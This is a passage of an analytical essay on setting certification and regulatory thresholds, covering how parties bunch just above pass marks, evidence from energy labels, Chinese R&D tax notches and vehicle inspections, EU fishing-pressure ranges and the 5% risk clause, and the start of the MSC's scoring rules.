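Several candidate numbers often remain after these considerations. In the example of unequal losses, the exact best aim was 55.3%, but the difference from 55% is too small to matter. The certifier might as well choose the round number, because it is easier to remember and gives negotiators who would otherwise argue over 54% and 56% an obvious place to stop.

A number that people already use has further advantages. If another label requires a stock of at least 40%, a certifier that is indifferent between 38% and 42% should probably choose 40% too, so that fisheries can use one assessment for both labels and the certifier can compare its results with existing records. These benefits are small, so they should only break ties. Rounding 55.3% to 50% because 50% sounds more natural would raise the average loss by 45%.

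The main objection is that people forget why someone chose the number and start to treat it as a scientific finding. In a mild example from metrology, the expanded uncertainty, U, is usually two standard deviations because two is convenient, and 95% confidence is itself a convention. ILAC describes a guard band of width U as common but adds that another multiple may suit some cases better. A faulty bearing does far more harm in an aircraft engine than in a desk fan, so there is no reason to expect the same multiple to suit both.

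Forgetting where a number came from can also lead to stacked margins. If a certifier picks 40% for convenience from a range of 35% to 45%, a later committee may assume that harm begins at 40% and add a guard band on top. The certifier can publish the range and the reason for the choice next to the number, so that the committee knows 40% was chosen for convenience. Choosing an awkward number such as 41.7% wouldn't help, since it would look even more like the result of a calculation.

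## How certified parties respond to a threshold

A certified party knows the requirement and can plan around it. If better performance costs money and only passing is rewarded, the party has a reason to do just enough to pass. The result is bunching, an excess of certified parties just on the passing side of the threshold. When outcomes barely depend on the exact threshold, the choice of number may therefore affect how parties perform more than it affects outcomes.

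### How far above the line a party aims

Suppose a certificate is worth b to a party, and each unit of performance costs c. The party's readings follow a normal distribution around its aim, with a standard deviation of s. If it aims a distance m above the threshold, its chance of passing is Φ(m/s), where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above the mean. The party chooses m to maximise

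bΦ(m/s) − cm.

Aiming one unit higher always costs c. It also makes a pass more likely, but the improvement shrinks as the aim moves away from the line. The party should stop where the extra expected reward equals the extra cost, which happens at

m = s√(2 ln(b/(cs√(2π)))).

With b = 10 and c = 1, the formula gives these results:

| Standard deviation of readings | Margin above the threshold | Chance of passing | Farthest below the line from which trying is worthwhile |
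|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 98% | 8.8 |
| 1 | 1.66 | 95% | 7.9 |
| 2 | 2.35 | 88% | 6.4 |
| 3 | 2.27 | 77% | 5.0 |

The last column applies to a party that would perform below the threshold if there were no certificate. A party 7 units below would try to pass if s were 1, but not if s were 2. As readings get noisier, parties at first aim higher, but eventually effort stops being worthwhile. If s is 4, nobody tries, because an extra unit of performance always adds less to the expected reward than it costs.

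Making a certificate more valuable widens the margin only a little. With s = 1, a tenfold increase in its value raises the margin from 1.66 to 2.72. A more valuable certificate mainly attracts parties that would otherwise have been too far below the threshold to seek certification.

The threshold doesn't appear in the formula, so moving it by one unit moves the aim by one unit. Suppose a unit is one percentage point of a stock's unfished size and s is 2. With a minimum of 40%, the fishery aims at 42.35%, and with a minimum of 50% it aims at 52.35%. Schaefer's model predicts a yield of about 98% of MSY with the lower minimum and almost 100% with the higher one, so raising the minimum by ten points increases the predicted yield by only about two points.

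A guard band also raises a fishery's target by the same amount. If the certifier adds a guard band of 4 points to the 40% minimum, the fishery adds its own margin and aims for 46.35% instead of 42.35%. When the variation is entirely measurement error, a fishery that aims for 42.35% already meets the true requirement, so the guard band prevents no false acceptances among fisheries that behave this way. It still protects against fisheries that make no effort to meet the requirement and would otherwise pass by luck.

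The one-for-one result depends on every unit being equally hard to add. *Tournaments with a Standard* (Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang, 2024) studies contestants for whom each extra unit of effort is harder than the last, and finds that effort is highest when the standard sits at a mode of performance, a level more common than those around it. If everyone who passes gets the same reward and performance follows a bell curve, half the contestants fail at that standard. A stricter standard makes them try less, because passing becomes too unlikely. A certifier whose outcome barely depends on the threshold has no reason to push parties to that point.

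### Why a range does not bring parties to the middle

If the certifier instead accepts any stock between 40% and 60%, with the same costs and s = 2, the fishery still aims at 42.35%, because the upper edge is almost nine standard deviations away. Parties aim slightly inside the edge that costs them less, and that edge varies by party. A fleet that wants a large catch this year prefers the lower edge, much as ministers who choose from a permitted range of fishing pressure may prefer its upper end. A fleet with a heavy fuel bill may prefer a larger stock.

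Aiming for the middle of the range makes sense only when readings vary a lot relative to the range's width and the certificate is valuable enough to justify the cost. With b = 100 and s = 5, the fishery aims at about 48.9%, because aiming higher would risk going over the upper edge.

An average requirement can do better, because averaging removes much of the noise and so lets the certifier set a narrow tolerance. Suppose the certifier averages ten independent yearly readings, each with a standard deviation of 2, and that b and c now cover the whole ten years. If the average may lie up to 5 points from 50%, the requirement works like any other range, and the fishery aims toward the less expensive edge, at about 46.2%. If the average may lie only 1 point away, the fishery aims at about 49.9% and passes 88% of the time. With a single reading, the same one-point tolerance would fail even a perfectly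 centred fishery 62% of the time.

A graded score that peaks at the centre also leads parties to aim closer to the centre, but not exactly at it. Suppose the reward is 10 at a stock size of 50% and falls with the square of the distance, reaching zero at 40% and 60%. The fishery aims at 45%, where one more point of stock adds as much reward as it costs. If the reward falls five times as fast, the fishery aims at 49%. Neither target depends on s, because random variation lowers the expected reward by the same amount wherever the fishery aims.

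A score proportional to the yield would be far too weak an incentive, since moving from 40% to 41% would cost 1 and add less than 0.08 to a reward that can reach at most 10. A certifier that uses a steeper score needs another reason to want parties in the middle, such as protection from bad years.

### Evidence of bunching

The evidence on refrigerators closely matches the theory. To earn ENERGY STAR, a US government label for energy-efficient products, a refrigerator must use a set percentage less electricity than the legal maximum. The government raised that percentage from 10% to 15% in 2004 and to 20% in 2008. *Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2022) compared the electricity use of full-size models on the US market from 2003 to 2010 with these requirements.

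Most models were either at the legal maximum or exactly at the label's requirement. When the government announced a stricter requirement, manufacturers introduced models that met it within the same year and later discontinued those that lost the label. Few models did better than the label required unless a revision was coming. Manufacturers had to test every model anyway, so they could presumably meet the requirement with little margin. They also had a good incentive to meet it, since Houde estimates that the label raised prices by 1% to 6%.

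Carmakers respond similarly to notches, the economists' term for points where a small change in behaviour causes a jump in a tax or subsidy. In the United States, both the Gas Guzzler Tax on cars with poor fuel economy and the mandatory fuel-economy labels have notches. *Car notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2012) found that carmakers precisely manipulated their ratings so that cars just qualified for better treatment under both policies.

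The most detailed evidence comes from China's InnoCom programme, which certifies high-technology firms and reduces their profit tax to 15%, from a standard rate of 33% before 2008 and 25% afterwards. To qualify, a firm must spend a minimum share of its sales on research and meet other conditions, such as employing enough graduates. The minimum was 5% until 2008, when the government replaced it with 6% for small firms, 4% for medium firms and 3% for large ones.

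Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, examined tax records and survey data covering about 300,000 manufacturers a year. Before the reform, firms bunched only at 5%. In 2011, each size group bunched at its own new threshold and not at the others. Large foreign-owned firms already paid low taxes before 2008 and didn't bunch, but they bunched at 3% once the reform removed that advantage. It is hard to explain this pattern without the certificate.

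To estimate how firms near each threshold would have been distributed without the programme, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the firms farther away. By this estimate, the programme raised reported research spending among firms near the threshold in 2011 by 25% for large firms, 17% for medium ones and 10% for small ones. About half of the large firms that could have moved up to the threshold didn't, probably because the other conditions were costly to meet.

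Some of the increase came from relabelling other expenses as research. Chinese accounts list research under administrative expenses, along with items such as travel and office equipment, so a firm can reach the threshold by relabelling those items. At the 3% threshold, large firms' other administrative expenses dropped by 0.8% of sales, equal to about a quarter of the research spending they needed to report. This drop doesn't prove relabelling, because firms that seek certification may differ from those that don't. Chen and colleagues therefore modelled how firms choose between real research and relabelling, and estimated that 24.2% of reported research spending was relabelled. They acknowledge that some firms may have actually shifted money to research, or started counting research they had previously missed.

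Inspectors can also alter the readings. Pierce and Snyder (2012), in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, found that the number of US vehicles with a given emissions result drops abruptly at the legal limit. Civel, Creti and colleagues, in *Certification, Manipulation and Competition*, found that results on France's mandatory home energy certificates bunch at the cutoffs between classes. They suggest that some certifiers manipulate results to give homes a better class.

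Competition for customers may be part of the reason certifiers misreport results. In Chile, private companies inspect vehicles. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that misreporting appeared as soon as these companies had to compete. Giving each local market to a single company lowered approval rates without making the service worse.

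### When bunching is harmless

Bunching shows that parties care about the certificate, but it doesn't show how much the outcome depends on the exact number. If every labelled fishery really holds its stock at 42%, the average yield is 97% of MSY, compared with almost 99% if the stocks are spread evenly between 40% and 60%. A certifier that cares only about yield can ignore the difference. Bunching matters more for refrigerators, because each further cut in electricity use saves more energy. Houde argues that the label can discourage manufacturers from offering very efficient models when enough buyers look only at whether a product has the label.

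The measured quantity itself must also have changed, not just the reported figure. If a Chinese firm reports research spending of 4% of sales, but a quarter of that is other spending relabelled as research, it really spends about 3%. This is harmless only if the outcome is just as good at 3%. Manipulation is therefore more likely to do harm when a certifier sets the minimum near the lower edge of the range where outcomes barely change than when it sets the minimum in the middle.

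Bunching also makes parties vulnerable to the same shock. Suppose a bad year takes 10 percentage points off every stock. If the stocks were spread evenly between 40% and 60%, the average yield would fall to about 95% of MSY. If they were all at 42%, it would fall to 87%. The difference in average yield between the two groups would grow from about one percentage point before the bad year to about eight after it. If bad years hit many stocks at once, the certifier should base the minimum on the yield stocks would give after a bad year.

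Finally, parties may avoid crossing a threshold if doing so brings a burden instead of a reward. A firm might stay small to avoid a tax, or an AI developer might keep a training run just below a regulatory threshold. *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers*, another working paper from the same bureau, examined the abolition of a payroll tax that applied only above a certain firm size. The tax had reduced the number of firms above the threshold by 18% and lowered employment, capital and value added at the affected firms by 10%. It also affected firms well away from the threshold, so counting only the firms that bunch just below a threshold can badly understate its harm.

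### Why pass/fail tests are common

One explanation for why so many certifiers use thresholds, despite the bunching and relabelling they can cause, is that sellers prefer them. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (2019), DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz consider a seller who chooses a test in private and can hide a bad result by claiming that the test gave no result. Buyers know that sellers do this, so they pay less for an uncertified product.

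In this model, the seller chooses the test that gives uncertified products the lowest price. If buyers expected any other test, the seller could secretly switch to this one, hide any bad result, and still receive the higher price that buyers pay when they see no certificate. The uncertified price depends on the results that sellers hide, so splitting the passing results into grades doesn't affect it. If a pass/fail test is cheaper than a graded one or more likely to give a result, sellers will use it.

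Sellers who set the pass mark for their own certification test will make it too easy. Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, buyers pay the average quality they expect, and the test gives no result half the time. An uncertified product then sells for about 41, so the seller sets the pass mark there, because any result above that is worth disclosing. A regulator that wanted prices to match true quality as closely as possible would set the pass mark at about 62. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that a minimum standard would make prices more informative. They also find that a monopoly certifier, to maximise its fee income, sets a higher standard than sellers would but tests fewer sellers.

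Quality improves steadily in this example, with no jump at 41 or 62. A pass/fail label is therefore not evidence that the outcome changes abruptly at the pass mark.

Quality is fixed in that model, but in practice parties can improve. *Non-Market Allocation Mechanisms* (Augias and Perez-Richet, 2022) studies a certifier or university that can't charge for places and wants to encourage applicants to invest in themselves. A pass mark motivates people just below it but gives nobody above it a reason to improve. A lottery with better odds for better applicants would encourage strong applicants, but it would also reject some people who had invested and discourage weaker ones from trying. If high performers are increasingly rare, these losses outweigh the gains, and a plain pass mark is best.

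The best scheme in this model still causes bunching. Let passing be worth 1, and let the effort of improving by d points be 0.01d² in the same units. Anyone up to 10 points below the pass mark improves just enough to reach it, and everyone further away gives up. If improvement takes four times as much effort, only people within 5 points try, and the best pass mark is lower. The proof assumes that each further point is worth the same to the certifier, so it doesn't directly cover a flat range. But if extra points above the pass mark are worth nothing, there is even less reason to use a lottery to encourage them.

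*Contest Design with Threshold Objectives* (Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg, 2021) comes closer to a flat range. In one version of the model, a contestant's output gains value for the designer only as it rises from a lower threshold to an upper one. One example is a health insurer that would rather have many customers exercise regularly than a few exercise for hours. If the designer can reward every contestant who qualifies, as a certifier can, the best scheme is a single pass mark between the two thresholds, given a standard condition on the distribution of abilities.

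Suppose each contestant can profitably produce any output up to their ability, and abilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If extra output adds value only between 20 and 50, the best pass mark is 50, which half the contestants can reach. If it adds value between 20 and 80, the best pass mark is 60, which 40% can reach. A mark of 80 would get more output from each person who passes, but only 20% would pass. The pass mark should never be higher than the point where further output stops being useful, which for a certifier is the lower edge of the flat range.

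This conclusion conflicts with the argument for choosing a number well inside the range because Elkind and colleagues assume that the designer knows where the edge is and measures output exactly.

If the prize money is fixed and the designer can use only rankings, the best contest may instead have three sizes of prize. But giving equal prizes to a suitable number of top contestants always achieves at least half as much as the best ranking scheme, and a designer who values simplicity may find that good enough.

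### Prices, quantities and flat benefits

A regulator can pay for each unit of performance instead of requiring a set level, and let parties decide how much to provide. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares the two approaches when the regulator doesn't know exactly what performance will cost.

Let β measure how sharply the benefit curve bends, and let γ do the same for the cost curve. Suppose the cost of an extra unit differs from the regulator's estimate by a random amount with standard deviation σ. If the regulator fixes the quantity, performance stays the same whether it turns out to be cheap or expensive. If it fixes the price, parties do more when performance is cheap and less when it is expensive. This saves σ²/(2γ) in costs on average. But performance now varies, which reduces the average benefit by βσ²/(2γ²). The net advantage of using a price is

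σ²(γ − β)/(2γ²).

A price is better than a fixed quantity if the cost curve bends more sharply than the benefit curve, and worse if the cost curve bends less. With γ = 1 and σ = 2, the price saves 2 in costs. If β is 0.1, the lost benefit is 0.2, so the price is better. If β is 3, the lost benefit is 6, and the regulator should fix the quantity.

β is small in a flat range, so Weitzman's result favours letting performance vary. The certifier should pay almost nothing for extra performance, because the right price equals the benefit of one more unit, which is close to zero in that range. Unless another outcome matters, the certifier should let parties choose any level in the range. Near an edge where the outcome falls steeply, β is large, so the same reasoning supports a firm limit near the edge and freedom above it, even though costs will lead most parties to settle close to the limit.

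The comparison assumes that the regulator can observe performance. Chen and colleagues used their model to compare the Chinese threshold with a tax credit for every yuan of research. The credit encouraged real research more cheaply when firms had little incentive to relabel, but the threshold could do better when relabelling was easy. Every firm that does research can claim a credit, so inspectors must spread their checks across them all. A threshold reduces the number of claimants, so inspectors can examine each one more closely.

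## Fishing-pressure ranges in European fisheries law

The European Union sets legal catch limits for fisheries rather than certifying them, and for many stocks it has replaced a single target for fishing pressure with a range. This is an unusually well-documented example of such a change, because scientists have simulated the effects of fishing at both ends of the ranges and the European Commission has reviewed how governments use them.

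The idea began with Pretty Good Yield, Hilborn's term for a sustainable catch of at least 80% of maximum sustainable yield (MSY). He found that the range of stock sizes that gives such a catch depends mainly on how much better young fish survive when there are fewer adults, and hardly at all on how fast the fish grow, when they mature or how many die of natural causes. Survival usually improves a lot, so a stock can shrink a long way before the catch falls much.

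### From a rule of thumb to a legal range

In 2014 the Commission asked the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) for advice on ranges that could be used in fisheries law. ICES is an intergovernmental body that advises the EU on catches in the northeast Atlantic. Rindorf, Dichmont and colleagues explain in *Food for thought* that Hilborn's 80% would have given managers a very wide range to choose from, so ICES chose 95%. In Schaefer's model, this choice reduces the permitted deviation from FMSY from 45% to 22% in either direction. ICES (2015) then published ranges for selected North Sea and Baltic stocks that reduce long-term yield by no more than 5%.

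The EU uses these ranges in its multiannual plans, regulations that each govern fishing in a whole sea area. It adopted plans for the Baltic in 2016, the North Sea in 2018, and the Atlantic's Western Waters and the western Mediterranean in 2019. In the Baltic and Atlantic areas, the Commission proposes a yearly catch limit for each stock, and fisheries ministers decide. The EU negotiates with Britain and Norway over shared stocks.

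The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)406* (2024), a review of the North Sea and Western Waters plans, describes two 5% limits in the legal definition of a range. Fishing anywhere in the range must reduce long-term yield by no more than 5% from MSY. It must also carry no more than a 5% probability that the spawning stock (the mature fish) falls below Blim, the level below which scientists expect the stock's ability to replace itself to suffer. If the upper end of a range meets the yield condition but not the risk condition, ICES has to lower it.

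Ministers can use the part of the range above FMSY only if the stock is large enough and they have a reason. In practice, large enough means above the trigger size at which managers have to start rebuilding the stock. The Commission's review gives two examples of reasons: letting boats catch the other species that live alongside the stock, and limiting a year-to-year cut in the catch to 20%.

### Why mixed fisheries need a range

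A fleet that caught only one species would gain nothing in the long run by fishing above FMSY. Rindorf, Cardinale and colleagues (2017) point out in *Fishing for MSY* that it would spend more on fishing without catching more. The stock and the average fish would both be smaller, and the catch would vary more from year to year.

Most trawlers catch several species at once, and the right amount of fishing differs between them. Suppose a fleet that catches hake and anglerfish together reaches FMSY for hake after 100 days at sea and FMSY for anglerfish after 150. No number of days meets both targets. In Schaefer's model, 100 days gives the maximum yield of hake but 89% of the maximum for anglerfish, and 150 days gives the maximum yield of anglerfish but 75% of the maximum for hake. If the law permits a 5% loss from each maximum, the range is 78 to 122 days for hake and 117 to 183 for anglerfish.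 The fleet can then fish for 120 days, within both ranges, and get 96% of each maximum.

The problem became more pressing when the EU banned discarding. Since January 2019, crews have had to land all the fish they catch from stocks with a catch limit, so a boat may have to stop fishing when its first quota runs out. Fishers call the species that stops them a choke species. *Food for thought* cites estimates that keeping fishing pressure on every species below its FMSY would mean losing more than half of the potential catch in several mixed fisheries, including those of the North Sea and the Iberian Sea, though the loss of profit would not necessarily be as large.

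A range solves the problem only if managers use different parts of it for different species. Rindorf and colleagues warn against fishing every stock at its upper bound. The species would still need different amounts of fishing, but the stocks would be smaller and boats would have to fish more. The extra fishing might keep more people employed for a while, but it would reduce profits if it continued.

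The species' needs also have to be fairly similar. If anglerfish in the example needed 200 days instead of 150, its range would start at 155 days and no longer overlap with hake's. For 2020, the Commission proposed cutting the Celtic Sea cod limit by 88%, to 189 tonnes. Ministers set it at 805 tonnes, because the lower limit would have stopped boats from catching whitefish from healthier stocks. A range that gives up 5% of the yield could not cover a gap that large. They also required more selective fishing gear, without which the limit would have had to be lower.

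The EU's Court of Justice ruled in January 2024 that ministers could set four catch limits for unavoidable by-catch above zero, the level ICES had advised. But it held that for the plans' target stocks, the duty to reach and maintain MSY applies "strictly and without exception". The flexibility within the ranges therefore matters more for those stocks.

### What happens at the two ends of the range

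Rindorf, Cardinale and colleagues tested whether a range that keeps 95% of the yield is automatically safe. They studied 19 stocks of eight species in the northeast Atlantic and the Baltic, from sprat to cod. For each stock, they simulated 1,000 populations for 150 years at a series of constant levels of fishing pressure. Growth, maturity, natural deaths and recruitment (the number of young fish that join the stock) varied at random. The simulations also included errors in the scientific advice, which the researchers usually estimated by comparing past forecasts with later assessments.

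FMSY is the fishing pressure that gives the highest median landings, and the range includes every pressure that gives at least 95% of those landings. The risk limit is the pressure at which the spawning stock has a 5% chance of being below Blim in any year.

On average, the range ran from 0.67 to 1.4 times FMSY, which is wider than Schaefer's model predicts. The spawning stock averaged 1.44 times BMSY at the lower end and 0.76 times BMSY at the upper end. Fishing at the lower end therefore leaves about 1.9 times the weight of spawning fish, with the same landings and less than half the fishing pressure. Managers can use these differences to choose between the two ends.

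Rindorf and colleagues also found that FMSY met the 5% risk limit for 81% of stocks, but the upper bound of the range met it for only 44%. These percentages match 13 and 7 of 16 stocks; the other three of the 19 stocks had no estimated risk limit. For two of the three stocks that failed at FMSY, central Baltic herring and northeast Arctic haddock, FMSY exceeded the limit by only 0.01 on the scale scientists use for fishing pressure. On this scale, 0.3 means removing about 26% of the fish each year if nothing else kills them.

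The legal cap on risk therefore changes some ranges much more than others:

| Stock | FMSY | Upper bound from yield alone | Risk limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Sea cod | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| North Sea saithe | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Western Baltic sole | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Baltic sprat | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.21 |

The cap makes no difference for cod. Above FMSY, it leaves more than half of the range for saithe and almost none for sole. For sprat, even FMSY is too high.

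### Why small species are more vulnerable

In the simulations, the risk limit rose with the maximum length of the species, while FMSY did not. Larger species therefore had more room between the pressure that maximises yield and the pressure that endangers the stock. Biologists often assume, by contrast, that small fish withstand fishing well because they grow and breed quickly.

The researchers attribute the difference to how fish gain weight. A cod keeps growing for many years after boats start to catch it, so the survivors of each generation become heavier and can make up for a poor year of recruitment. A sprat is close to its full size early in life, so the spawning stock depends more on the newest generations. In a worked example that assumes the same fishing pressure and natural mortality for both types of fish, losing one generation reduces the spawning stock by 15% for a slow-growing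 species such as cod and by 25% for a fast-growing one such as sprat. Losing two in a row reduces it by 20% for the slow-growing species and 39% for the fast-growing one.

Rindorf and colleagues turned this into a rule of thumb for bony fish. For species that grow to less than about 20 cm, even fishing at FMSY is probably too risky. For species that grow to less than about 50 cm, fishing in the part of the range above FMSY is probably too risky. For larger species, the upper part is probably safe, but scientists should check it before managers use it.

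The check is necessary because the rule has many exceptions. Among the stocks with a risk limit, the upper bound was safe for two of the seven from species under 50 cm and for only five of the nine from larger species. It was unsafe for all the haddock and saithe stocks, although saithe can grow to more than a metre. The researchers also advise against applying the results for large fish to sharks, rays and other less productive species.

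### Whether FMSY should be a target or an upper limit

In *The ICES MSY approach to reference point estimation is not precautionary* (2025), Winker, Cardinale and colleagues argue that even FMSY is often too high. They criticise EQSIM, a program ICES has used to set fishing-pressure targets for about three-quarters of its data-rich stocks. Rindorf, Cardinale and colleagues had used it for all but one of their stocks.

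EQSIM leaves out much of the process by which scientists and ministers set catch limits. Scientists assess the stock this year with data up to last year, and ministers use the result to set next year's catch. If the stock shrinks in the meantime, the limit is too high. EQSIM doesn't simulate this delay and applies a chosen fishing pressure directly. It also can't handle separate sexes or seasons, so scientists have to simplify their stock assessments before they use it.

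Winker and colleagues compared EQSIM with a program that simulates the yearly cycle of assessment, forecast and catch limit. They tested four stocks: two species of anglerfish and blackspot seabream off Spain and Portugal, and pollack in the Celtic Seas and the English Channel. When fished at EQSIM's estimate of FMSY, three of the spawning stocks had more than a 5% chance of falling below Blim. Seabream met the 5% risk limit, but EQSIM's estimate was 11% higher than the FMSY in the stock assessment.

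They then looked for fishing pressures that would keep about 95% of the long-term yield:

| Stock | EQSIM's FMSY | FMSY from the new program | Reduced pressure | Yield lost at reduced pressure | Extra spawning stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White anglerfish | 0.198 | 0.179 | 0.118 | 5% | 77% |
| Black-bellied anglerfish | 0.530 | 0.367 | 0.260 | 5% | 80% |
| Pollack | 0.337 | 0.288 | 0.214 | 4% | 20% |
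| Blackspot seabream | 0.110 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 5% | 50% |

The paper describes the reduced pressures as around 60% of EQSIM's estimates, although the individual figures range from 49% to 64%. Catches also varied less from year to year at lower pressures. Winker and colleagues therefore propose that ICES treat FMSY as an upper limit and set targets below it, which would remove the upper half of the legal range.

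The pollack result is the clearest evidence that the delay matters. For the other three stocks, the two programs also differed in how they treated males and females, so the comparison can't separate the two causes. For pollack, both programs used the same population model, but EQSIM's estimate still broke the risk limit. If the same is true of other stocks, Rindorf, Cardinale and colleagues' figure of 81% is too high. But four stocks are too few to show how common the problem is.

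The small loss of yield also depends on the assumption, made in all four of Winker and colleagues' models, that a larger spawning stock never produces fewer young. If crowding or cannibalism reduced the number of young, leaving more adults in the sea would reduce the yield more. In Schaefer's model, fishing at 60% of FMSY loses 16% of the yield, about three times the loss in these simulations.

Fishers would also lose money at first. A fleet that suddenly cuts its fishing pressure by 40% will catch nearly 40% less in the first year, because the stock hasn't had time to grow. Winker and colleagues concede these short-term losses and suggest lowering the pressure gradually. A boat owner with a loan to repay may still care more about the next three years than about the average catch over several decades.

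ICES appears to accept part of the criticism. It had already warned in 2019 that EQSIM's estimates might not be precautionary. According to Winker and colleagues, ICES is discussing how to phase out the program but still uses it for new estimates. ICES has also recently proposed a long-term target of 95% of MSY instead of MSY.

Some scientists object that the replacement program is also a short cut. A full simulation would repeat the whole stock assessment in every simulated year, whereas the short cut takes the stock's true size from the model and adds random error. Winker and colleagues agree that the full method is the gold standard, but say it takes too long for routine use. They also acknowledge their method may understate the risk if the original assessment is wrong. This objection is a reason for more caution about FMSY, so it doesn't support fishing above it.

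### How often ministers use the upper part

When the Commission consulted fishing organisations for its 2024 review, the French national fisheries committee regretted that ministers did not use the flexibility in the plans. An advisory council for the south-western Atlantic wanted ministers to use the upper ranges more widely, for economic reasons. Some scientists replied that the ranges had made little difference and that ministers should aim for FMSY itself.

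The review gives examples of ministers using the upper part of the range for two stocks, but it is not a complete count. For southern hake, off Spain and Portugal, ministers set the catch limit in the upper part for 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The stock was in good condition, and a lower limit would have stopped boats from using their quotas for anglerfish and megrim. In 2021 ministers followed precautionary advice instead. For northern hake, the EU used the upper part in 2022 to keep the cut to 20% when the scientific advice called for a larger one.

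These examples add up to five yearly decisions, whereas ministers set 62 of 78 catch limits in line with FMSY for 2020 alone. Ministers therefore seem to use the upper part of the range only occasionally, at least in the North Sea and the Western Waters.

Ministers have also used the lower part of the range to protect weaker stocks. Every year they set the limit for Norway lobster in the Skagerrak and Kattegat within that part, because the trawls also catch cod from a depleted stock. They did the same for Celtic Sea haddock in 2020 to protect cod and whiting.

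Ministers rarely use the upper part of the range, probably more because of the legal conditions on its use than because of the range's width, so this doesn't show that they prefer the middle. The European Commission says it makes full use of the flexibility in the Atlantic and proposes either FMSY or, where the legal conditions are met, the upper level. This fits the prediction that parties who are free to choose within a range will move to the edge that suits them.

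The western Mediterranean plan limits days at sea instead of tonnes, and ministers must set the number of days within the range for the most vulnerable stock. The upper part of the range has remained unused there for a different reason. According to STECF's *82nd Plenary Report* (2026), from the Commission's scientific committee for fisheries, nobody had adequately tested the upper bounds. In its stock assessments, the committee assumed that they were unsafe and advised against fishing above FMSY, so the Commission couldn't use them.

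The Commission asked STECF in July 2026 to complete the tests. By then the most vulnerable stocks were two populations of Norway lobster. An earlier analysis of one had found that its upper bound carried more than a 5% risk and had to be lowered. That analysis was out of date, and the other population had never been analyzed. STECF concluded that a new simulation program could test both, but only after scientists had checked its many settings and assumptions.

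The committee's earlier work also shows that a very flat yield curve can make a range harder to define. For some Mediterranean stocks, yield fell so slowly above FMSY that the scientists couldn't find the point at which 5% was lost. For others, the curve kept rising and had no clear peak. In such cases managers can't derive an upper bound from the yield condition and have to base it on the risk of collapse or on a convention.

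The committee had set ranges using formulas borrowed from work on North Sea and Baltic stocks. Later simulations found that these ranges were safe in the long term, but catches within them varied from 85% to 105% of the catch at the committee's estimate of FMSY. Fishing within some of these ranges could therefore reduce the catch by more than the 5% that the law allows.

### The dispute over the 5% risk clause

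Besides the 5% risk cap in the definition of a range, the plans for the Baltic, the North Sea and the Western Waters require ministers to set every catch limit so that the spawning stock has less than a 5% probability of falling below Blim. In December 2023 the Commission proposed deleting this clause.

The two rules differ in the period they cover. ICES uses simulations to check that a given fishing pressure keeps the average risk low over many years. The clause applies to each yearly decision, whatever state the stock is in. A fishing pressure can therefore pass the long-term test and still breach the clause after a few bad years for the stock.

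Suppose scientists forecast that a stock will be 20% above Blim next year, with a forecast error whose standard deviation is about 20%. The stock then has an 18% chance of being below Blim. If closing the fishery would raise the forecast to 30% above Blim, the risk would still be about 9%. The clause would then require ministers to close the fishery even though closure couldn't bring the risk below 5%. To meet the clause, the forecast would have to be about 39% above Blim.

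In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the European Commission argues that the clause can force ministers to suspend a fishery, with severe effects on fishing communities. Under other parts of the plans, ministers are to choose measures case by case when a stock is too small, and suspension is only one possibility. The Commission calls the law inconsistent and notes that ICES's advice already includes the long-term 5% test. It reports that most of the stakeholders it consulted, mainly from the Baltic, shared its concerns. It did not assess the proposal's likely effects, saying that there were no other policy options.

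Environmental groups around the Baltic treat the clause as an important legal safeguard. In CCB's *Joint NGO recommendations on Baltic Sea fishing opportunities for 2026* (2025), they ask the Commission to change its requests to ICES so that the advice keeps the risk below 5%, as the Baltic plan requires. They also want ministers to set catches well below the FMSY level. In their view, ICES's current advice doesn't aim to rebuild stocks by a definite date or leave enough fish for other marine animals.

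Both sides can use the Baltic to support their case. ICES advises zero catch of eastern cod, western cod and western herring there, and CCB reports that none of these stocks has recovered enough after several years without targeted fishing. The Commission could argue that closing a fishery doesn't always reduce the risk quickly. The environmental groups can reply that managers need to act earlier, while a stock is still well above Blim.

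The Commission is right that a yearly limit on risk makes little sense when no decision that year can meet it. But instead of deleting the clause, the law could give a depleted stock a fixed number of years to get back below a 5% risk. This would allow some fishing in the meantime and set the deadline that the environmental groups want. Deleting the clause would make the law rely more heavily on ICES's long-term test, and EQSIM's estimates failed that test for three of the four stocks that Winker and colleagues examined.

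## How the Marine Stewardship Council certifies fish stocks

The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) runs the most prominent sustainability label for wild-caught seafood. Unlike the EU, it can't set catch limits. It can only grant or refuse the label, which fisheries seek because it may open new markets or raise prices. The environmental group WWF and the food company Unilever created MSC in 1997, after the cod of the Grand Banks off Canada collapsed, according to *The MSC experience* (2014) by Agnew, Gutiérrez and two colleagues, all of whom worked for MSC.

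MSC set out its current stock-status rule in version 3.0 of its Fisheries Standard (MSC, 2022) and kept the same levels and probabilities in version 3.1, the latest version (MSC, 2024). According to MSC's *Fisheries Program Revisions*, version 4 should appear in September 2027, and fisheries can keep using the older version 2.01 in the meantime. The stock-status rule isn't on the list of topics for revision.

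### Scores, averages and conditions

The MSC writes the standard, and separate companies hired by the fisheries do the assessments. They score each fishery under three principles, which cover the stocks it targets, its effects on the rest of the ecosystem, and its management. *Testing the sensitivity of fishery assessment scores* (2024) counts 27 to 29 indicators under the three principles, each made up of narrower questions.

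Assessors score each indicator in steps of five. *Performance indicators (PIs)*, a glossary entry from ISSF, a foundation for sustainable tuna fishing, describes a score of 60 as the minimum acceptable performance, 80 as global best practice and 100 as near-perfect. To pass, a fishery needs an average of at least 80 on each principle and at least 60 on every indicator.

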